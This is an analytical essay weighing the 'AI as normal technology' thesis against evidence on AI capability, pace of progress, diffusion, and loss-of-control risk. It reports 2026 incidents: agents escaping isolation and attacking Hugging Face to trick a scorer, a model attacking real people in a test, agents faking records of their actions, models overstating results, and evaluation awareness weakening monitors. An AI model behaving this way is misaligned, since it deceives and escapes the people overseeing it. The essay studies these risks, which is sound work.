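In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe today's AI as a tool that people control, and predict that it will change the economy profoundly, but over decades. They also want governments to treat AI as a tool under human control. To deal with catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, and they oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted actors.

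The prediction depends on separating the invention of a technology from its diffusion, or spread into use. Narayanan divides the path from invention to diffusion into four stages in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | A language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
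| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps users | Models are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and safety matters |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

Success at one stage may mean little at the next. A model can pass the bar exam, but practicing law involves more than answering exam questions. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because engineers could test them in harder traffic only after they had proved safe in easier traffic.

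Electricity is the main precedent. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work. That took new buildings and newly trained workers, and most of the change happened about forty years after the station opened.

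In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis almost tautological. They say that because benefits and harms come from deployment, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. This makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the thesis. But they also make two predictions that could turn out to be wrong: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

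The guide also says the thesis would hold even under recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a better design cannot remove them. In 2026 Narayanan was less absolute, accepting that a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement would change his assessment. Evidence about the pace of AI research therefore now bears on the thesis, which it did not under their stated position in 2025.

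### The replies

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected in 2025 that AI would begin improving itself within two to ten years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong users. Their evidence that AI spreads slowly included about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cited a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project replies that eager users, not cautious institutions, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which they could do without a hospital committee buying anything.

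It also argues that the long development of self-driving cars probably doesn't show a lasting limit on the pace of AI progress. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the machines were probably inefficient learners, and later ones may not be. This is a fair point about learning, but proving that a driver is safe takes time however fast it learned. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 percent confident that its death rate was lower.

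The group's argument about which users matter is harder to answer. In its forecasts, the important early users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model the day training ends, since it needs no regulator's approval and its staff know how the model works. If the main effect of AI in the next few years is to speed up AI research, slow adoption in hospitals will do little to delay that effect.

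The two sides agree that progress will probably be continuous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation in AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project replies that its model has no discontinuities either, but that continuous progress can still be steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

Other replies dispute the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some of the AI systems it considers would start a debate about whether to free them and give them legal rights, which no one has had to consider for electric motors. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet. Both may be right without affecting the prediction about decades. Two other comments are about how people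 have received these views, so they are not evidence about AI itself. *AI is not normal technology* attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. The technology publisher O'Reilly's site, which supports the essay, describes the belief that AI is unprecedented as received wisdom that has shaped investment and policy.

### Ability

The closest familiar technology to a current AI model is probably the general-purpose computer, which also does thousands of unrelated jobs, but somebody had to write a program for each one. A current model takes instructions in ordinary language and can write the program itself. Matching each of its abilities to a separate precedent, such as chess engines for strategy and calculators for arithmetic, would hide this difference, as the same method did with genetic information.

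The most striking evidence about ability is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians obtained with AI in November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It was one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The discontinuity method cannot measure the size of this advance because there is no trend line for such an event, but the proof can be compared with forecasts. In a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers, AI Impacts included a question about when AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was that the chance would not reach 50% for more than ten years.

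That forecast is a good one to use because the researchers named the kind of problem before anyone knew which famous problem would be solved. The proof came at least seven years before the typical respondent expected even odds of success. This should make people doubt forecasts from the same period that put comparable intellectual work decades away. It does not show that the respondents were careless, since someone who expects even odds in the mid-2030s may still allow a 10 or 20 percent chance of success by 2026.

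Computers have helped with famous proofs before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. They had worked out the method themselves, and their program could only check those cases.

The proof is much weaker evidence about ability in general. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, so developers can train models on mathematics by rewarding correct answers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that AI can far surpass people at chess, where computing power is the limit. They claim that most work is not like chess, and tests of work that is harder to check give this claim some support.

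*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models that Epoch AI, a research group, tested on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two scored nearly the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

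METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But within a year, the better models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, so this weakness may not be permanent.

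Judged by its best results, AI has no close precedent in ability, because no earlier machine could do research-level mathematics, program competently and hold an ordinary conversation. Those results do not show that a model can do any particular job, and Epoch's results are a reason to check each job separately.

### Pace

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which its success rate is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

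In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour, and METR reported that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, twenty months later. This gives:

- doublings since March 2025: log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75, or one every 4.2 months
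- horizon if the old trend had held: 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours
- lead over the old trend: 4.75 × 7 − 20 ≈ 13 months

Other calculations support the seven-month figure. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gives a historical doubling time of about 210 days, falling to 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's latest estimate, based on many models rather than just two end points, is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

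A thirteen-month lead is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires before it counts a jump, but hardly anything could qualify in such a fast field. To be ten years ahead, models would have needed to double their time horizon twenty times since March 2025, to about a million hours, or more than 500 years of one person's working time. The result shows that AI progress has sped up without a leap comparable to the nuclear one, but it is a poor measure of how much the change matters. A manager who could give a model an hour's work in early 2025 can now give it more than three days' work with the same chance of success. The old trend would have led her to plan for slightly less than one day.

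The two ends of the comparison come from different sets of tasks. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, as its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes. By then they could hardly measure the best models, so METR had to add longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about twelve hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

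The times for human workers are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affected the old and new tasks equally would cancel out. If it affected only the new tasks, AI could be from about 5 to 22 months ahead of the old trend.

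Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may also not always represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of task length. If so, models made part of their earlier progress easily, as their horizons rose from two to thirty minutes, and the progress since March 2025, all of it above thirty minutes, is more impressive by comparison.

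Cotra's forecasts show how hard the pace is to judge, even for someone who follows it closely. In January 2026 she guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would stay below about 40. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her first guess but not directly comparable, because she was predicting results on tasks like those in the old set, and the new ones are harder.

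Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check, and progress on messier work looks slower. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a report on how well its coding agents handle work that its own researchers need done. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). Completing just under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a horizon of perhaps three hours on OpenAI's research work, about a ninth of METR's figure.

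Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stricter comparison, using the length of task at which models succeed 80 percent of the time (their 80 percent horizon). For the same models, extrapolations from METR's data give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He is right that a long horizon on a benchmark does not guarantee similar performance on office work. But the ratios may exaggerate the gap, because some of the tasks that employees assign may be impossible. If more than one in five tasks of every length were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent at any length.

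The change of pace is not unusually large. The doubling time of AI's time horizon has fallen from seven months to about four, a speed-up of between 1.7 and 1.9 times depending on the recent figure used, whereas printing sped up the growth of book production 2.4 times. But even the original seven-month doubling time lacks a good precedent. At the recent rate, time horizons would grow in about four years by the same factor that solar module prices fell by in 57 years. Hours of work and dollars per module measure different things, so this comparison cannot show that AI matters more than solar power. But if the recent rate continued, time horizons would grow more than fiftyfold while a legislature spent two years passing a law.

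### AI that speeds up AI research

A fast trend would be more worrying if AI itself were making it faster. METR spent eleven weeks investigating whether this was happening at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is an index of benchmark scores that has been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

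METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If the pace really is 1.9 times what it was, AI would then have added about 70 percent of the old pace, and everything else about 20 percent. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

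However, the estimate is fragile. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. The estimate also doesn't independently confirm the time horizons, because METR produced both and both depend mostly on tasks with clear answers.

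AI progress also sped up before models could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates a clear acceleration to 2024, when companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons*, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The pace had not slowed by November 2026. AI help with research would explain that, but the slowdown could also still come in 2027.

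For recursive self-improvement, it matters whether the pace keeps rising. If AI doubled the rate of progress once and it then stayed constant, five years would bring ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the rate doubled again every year, five years would bring 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 years' worth. One year of data from one company is consistent with either possibility.

People still do parts of AI research that AI would have to take over before it could improve itself without them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test of whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully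 solving the task, but they already knew of the method. METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2, a later and stronger model, was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. OpenAI, in a September report also called *Research acceleration* (2026), said it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

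The nearest familiar case is chip design. Engineers have used computers to design the next generation of chips for decades, and modern chips would be impossible without them. Computers took over layout and checking, but people still decided what to build, and progress stayed close to the industry's own timetable. AI research still resembles this, though machines do a larger share of the thinking. The resemblance would end if models began to choose research directions well, but Epoch and METR found them weakest at this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

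### Spread

By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. AI spread quickly in part because the internet had already spread. Computers were expensive, but anyone with a phone could open ChatGPT for free. A fairer comparison is with another online service, Threads, a social network that Meta launched in 2023. Threads signed up 100 million users in five days, with the help of people's existing Instagram accounts, whereas ChatGPT took about two months to reach that many.

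Opening an app is also only an early stage of adoption. The same study found that workers used AI for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a forty-hour week. Narayanan puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to saving a quarter of the time spent using AI. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure, since Amazon changed retailing even though people spend only minutes a week on it, and suggests looking at what people will pay instead.

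Use and spending have grown a lot since. More than a billion people now use AI, and OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). But revenue may not keep growing so fast. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at roughly $50 billion for two months.

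The effects on jobs are harder to see. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, although nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists clearly beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in eleven occupations exposed to AI, to their pay records. It found that chatbots saved about 3 percent of working time on average, and it ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent.

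American payroll records are less reassuring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. The two results are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. Both studies end before agents could do several hours of work on their own. They therefore describe the spread of chatbots and may be a poor guide to what comes next.

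Small economic effects by 2025 are weak evidence for the normal-technology thesis. Electricity would have had almost no visible effect on factory statistics four years after Edison opened his power station, and the AI Futures Project also did not expect AI to have large effects outside AI companies by this stage. The two sides' predictions differ on what would happen if models became able to do most office work reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect firms to need many years to reorganise, while the AI Futures Project would expect AI to help them do it.

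So far, the spread of AI has clear precedents. People have tried it about as readily as they try any free online service, and organisations are adapting to it slowly, as factories did to electricity. AI companies are the exception, because they face few of the obstacles in the last two rows of Narayanan's table. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. A hospital would have to settle who is liable for AI's mistakes before spending money on it at that rate.

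## Finding which AI risk arguments need AI to be unprecedented

Many warnings about AI would be sound even if AI were no more unusual than electricity, so people can act on them without settling whether it is unprecedented. For example, a fraudster can use a new AI model on the day it comes out, however long hospitals take to adopt it. The warning that people could permanently lose control of AI depends much more on how AI differs from earlier technologies.

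### Risks that need no novelty

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts AI risks into misuse (people using AI to do harm), misalignment (AI systems pursuing the wrong goals), and systemic risks (those that come from AI's effects on society as a whole).

Misuse of technology has many precedents. Criminals used the telephone and the car, and the laws against fraud and robbery still applied. Weapons are a harder case, but even there a difference of degree is enough to cause concern. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood but killed nobody, because its members had grown a harmless strain. They had money and scientific training but lacked the right skills. An AI model that supplied those skills would weaken any law that relies on such weapons being hard to make, even if the model were otherwise no more unusual than a good textbook.

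Arguments that AI could cause accidents don't need it to be unprecedented either. In 2012 faulty trading software lost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. An AI agent with the same access could cause a similar loss, and a cap on how much a program can trade would limit the damage in both cases.

Concentration of power is also an old problem. By the 1880s Standard Oil controlled about 90 percent of American oil refining without AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes communities that are losing control because AI companies' goals conflict with theirs, but steel companies' goals could conflict with a community's just as easily. One version of the argument does need AI to be unprecedented. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that once a state has automated its main functions,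 someone could seize power with fewer people's cooperation. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament. Machine guns also let a few soldiers control a crowd, but they still required soldiers who were willing to fire them.

A familiar risk can still be large. Cars are an ordinary technology, and they kill more than a million people a year.

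### What loss of control requires

In a catastrophic loss of control, AI systems act against people's interests and nobody can stop or correct them. The usual argument for expecting this has four premises: AI systems will outperform people, they will pursue aims their makers did not intend, they will improve faster than people's ability to oversee them, and the resulting failure will be irreversible.

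Someone who gives each of the four premises a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of all four at about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, the chance is about 41 percent. So a person can find every step likely and still think the conclusion is probably false. These figures may understate the risk, though, because the same disaster could happen in other ways. A system that was better than people only at hacking might be enough to cause it.

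The corporation is the nearest precedent for the first half of the argument. A large company can design an airliner, which no individual could do, and it may pursue aims its founders never intended. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade. Two centuries later it ruled much of India with its own army. This supports the idea that people can create something powerful whose aims then drift. The British government took over the company's territories in 1858, which suggests that people can also regain control, but this came a century after the company's first great conquest and followed a major uprising.

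The reassuring part of this precedent may not apply to AI. A corporation consists of people who can leak documents, refuse orders and go to prison, and who think no faster than the officials who regulate them. If AI systems did all the employees' work, those checks would disappear.

### Two incidents in 2026

Evidence that AI systems pursue unintended aims can now come from observing the systems themselves, not only from precedents. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have mainly wanted to find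 out how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Agents took part even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

The incident is good evidence that a modest aim can lead to a serious crime that nobody ordered. It is not evidence that AI systems want power for its own sake, because students who steal an exam paper have similar motives. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks by running experiments whose results would help the group.

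The same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a hacking test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly but to a lesser degree, so one developer's training methods cannot fully explain the behaviour.

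### Can oversight keep up?

Pathogens are the nearest precedent for something that improves faster than people can oversee it. Bacteria have evolved resistance to one antibiotic after another without any intelligence. But evolution doesn't plan ahead, and people have still controlled most diseases and eradicated smallpox.

Chan and colleagues use viruses to show why faster research might not help defenders as much as attackers. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Designing it faster would have saved very little of that time. In computer security, by contrast, attack and defence could both happen as fast as AI can work.

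AI oversight is already under strain. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get far less time with new models than they used to. The Hugging Face transcripts were so long that METR's investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully faked the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale.

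Companies commonly use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

Models may also suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audit, 43 percent of the model's transcripts linked such a suspicion to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. It criticises Anthropic for not saying how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

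Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models behave well when they suspect a test. Suppose a safe model passes 99 percent of the time and an unsafe one 20 percent of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by about 5. But if the unsafe model suspects a test 96 percent of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes about 97 percent of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.02. That is the worst case, and nobody has shown that current models are like this. Still, a developer who cannot rule it out should put much less weight on good test results.

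### Whether the argument needs a singularity

Critics often attack a much stronger claim about speed. Under the singularity hypothesis, self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that supporters of the hypothesis have not justified assuming the growth it requires.

Fast growth often levels off. In 1960 a model of population growth predicted that the human population would become infinite by 2026. Ideas also get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains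 on measures such as chess ratings.

Chan and colleagues reply with estimates of the returns to research effort, a number that allows for ideas getting harder to find. Fully automated AI research would speed up if this number is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. The estimates they cite for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If the number stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

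Those are big conditions, since the data are limited and the process could stall if each new generation needed larger experiments than the available chips could run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also says the returns might be high enough for runaway growth but calls the evidence inconclusive.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) agrees with part of Thorstad's criticism. Growth can run away to infinity only if the time AI takes to produce its next improvement shrinks towards zero, and steps such as training make that unlikely. Ord finds it more plausible that growth would speed up for a while, settle at a very fast steady rate and eventually level off.

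He also points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so when ratings rise linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, so chess is poor evidence for either side.

Loss of control does not require a singularity. Suppose each new generation of AI takes three months to build and is twice as capable as the last by some useful measure. This is ordinary exponential growth, but after two years the systems would be 256 times as capable, and the people overseeing them could easily fail to keep up.

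Thorstad anticipates arguments for AI risk that don't rely on a singularity. He says their supporters must explain how AI could gain power over everyone while rivals competed with it and people had time to react, and why anyone needs to act now. Recent progress in AI has made it much easier to explain why action is urgent, but it is still hard to explain how a system without overwhelming superiority would defeat everyone else.

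### Failures that cannot be undone

Invasive species are the best precedent for a release that nobody can reverse. In 1935 Australian officials imported about a hundred cane toads to eat beetles in sugar-cane fields. The toads did little to control the beetles, spread across northern Australia and now number perhaps 200 million. Most introduced species die out or do little harm, so the officials could have pointed to a good record of past introductions.

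Chan and colleagues imagine AI systems that escape onto other people's computers and form networks that are hard to contain. A model can copy itself faster than a toad can breed, but somebody has to pay for the expensive chips and electricity it needs. The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, so it provides little evidence that a failure would be permanent, though it is strong evidence about unintended aims.

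The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test, after operators had disabled emergency systems. The two incidents of 2026 also happened during tests, so Chernobyl supports the worry that testing can itself be dangerous. It also weakens the claim that an accident could end humanity, because most of Europe carried on as before, although the area around the plant is still largely empty. Thorstad notes that even a deliberate attempt to use all existing nuclear weapons for that purpose would probably fall far short of killing everyone. Although lasting damage has many precedents, the permanent defeat of humanity has none, so the premise that AI could cause it is the one that most needs AI to be unprecedented.

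### The case for ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first making its goals match theirs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthroughs. In their original essay, they recommend familiar methods, such as giving a program only the access it needs, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. They also expect businesses to avoid poorly controlled AI, since its mistakes would cost them money.

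The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages that was not designed to keep its users apart. A careful engineer could have closed that gap with existing methods, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But OpenAI is a rich company that had good reason to be careful in a hacking test, and it still failed to isolate its agents.

The number of agents also affects whether a control is adequate. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in a control. If 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one finds it is above 99.99 percent. If that agent can tell the others, the control provides little protection, even though it would stop 999 in 1,000 agents acting alone.

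Some ordinary controls do not exist yet for AI. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI by invitation, and the company could redact non-public information, though METR says its report marks any important redactions. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that controlling AI needs no breakthrough, but after 2026 it is harder to believe that control is easy.

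### Testing the nuclear comparison both ways

The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to alarm about AI, because it shows that a technology can go from the laboratory to catastrophe before most people have heard of it. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the destruction of Hiroshima. But the comparison also makes AI look less alarming, because a physicist in 1939 could calculate how much energy fission would release, and nobody can do a similar calculation for the damage a future AI system might cause.

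People also cite nuclear weapons as reassurance about AI, because only nine countries have them and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But countries need uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, and inspectors can count the plants that produce them, whereas a thief can copy a trained AI model like any other file. Training the most powerful models does require huge data centres, so nuclear-style inspection would work better for the training of AI than for its use. Bombs also have no aims, so eighty years of controlling them is no evidence about whether people can control an AI that has aims.

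Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, compared the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, so the company's uranium is not immediately deadly, but the process that made it might soon produce something that is. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything with a definite test of success, including making better AI.

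A plant that has enriched uranium to 15 percent has done nearly nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons-grade material, and it can finish with the same machines. Nobody knows how far AI that can produce a mathematical proof is from AI that can improve itself without people, or whether the same methods will get there. Epoch AI's tests, in which models struggled to invent a new training method, suggest that something is still missing. But Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The uranium comparison can't show that the remaining distance is short, though it is a good reason to measure it.

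Enriched uranium would also cause alarm long before it reached 15 percent, because inspectors check enrichment plants from the start. AI has no equivalent international inspections.

### Losing the base rates

If AI is unprecedented, popular arguments on both sides are much weaker. Optimists cannot rely on people having survived every earlier technology, because none of those technologies pursued aims of its own. The pessimistic argument that more intelligent species displace less intelligent ones is also unreliable, because no species has ever designed, trained and tested its successor.

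It is tempting to fill the gap with a formula. One old rule for estimating the chance of something that has happened in some number of earlier cases is

chance next time = (times it has happened + 1) / (number of cases + 2).

Suppose someone counts 24 earlier technologies as important as AI, none of which destroyed humanity. The rule then gives a 1/26 chance, or about 4 percent, that AI will. If AI is the first member of its class, the rule gives 1/2. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the danger. The first is also biased, because people can count only the technologies they survived.

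People who give up base rates for the whole question can still use them for parts of it. Ecologists know something about how often released species spread, and security engineers know how often isolated systems leak. Evidence from AI systems is better where it exists, and it now exists for unintended aims.

### How likely the danger has to be

Governments must decide before anyone can settle the probability. Suppose that needless special rules would cost 1 unit and that failing to have special rules when they were needed would cost 20. Let *p* be the chance that they are needed. If the rules work, adopting them is better when

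(1 − p) × 1 < p × 20, which means p > 1/21, or about 5 percent.

The person who gave each premise of the loss-of-control argument even odds arrived at 6 percent, which is just enough. But if the rules prevented only half of the loss, the threshold would rise to 1/11, or about 9 percent, and 6 percent would no longer be enough.

The figure of 20 is only an illustration, and many people would say it is far too low for human extinction. But if the loss is a million units, special rules are worthwhile once the chance that they are needed passes about one in a million, and it is easy to invent a frightening story that seems at least that likely. A well-known objection is that stakes this large could therefore justify almost anything. They could also justify the opposite policy, since someone can imagine special rules causing the catastrophe, perhaps by leaving one ruthless government with the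 only advanced AI. Nobody can tell which of two one-in-a-million stories is more likely. The objection succeeds against arguments that rely on stakes alone, but it is much weaker when the estimated chance is several percent and there is direct evidence for some of the premises.

Precaution can also do harm in ordinary ways. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear reactors early and burned more coal than it otherwise would have, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. Strict rules on AI could delay medical treatments or leave a few companies in control. If needless rules do 5 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold rises from 5 to 20 percent.

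A government can reduce these drawbacks by introducing rules in stages and making them easy to reverse. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, starting with compulsory reports on how far companies have automated AI research. Ord lists stronger options, including limits on how much AI capabilities may increase each month and compulsory pauses when they reach certain levels.

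Suppose the chance that special rules are needed is 3 percent, below the threshold. Compulsory reporting imposes a burden of 0.05 units and leads to needless special rules in a tenth of the cases where there is no danger. The government adopts full rules as soon as the reports show they are needed.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
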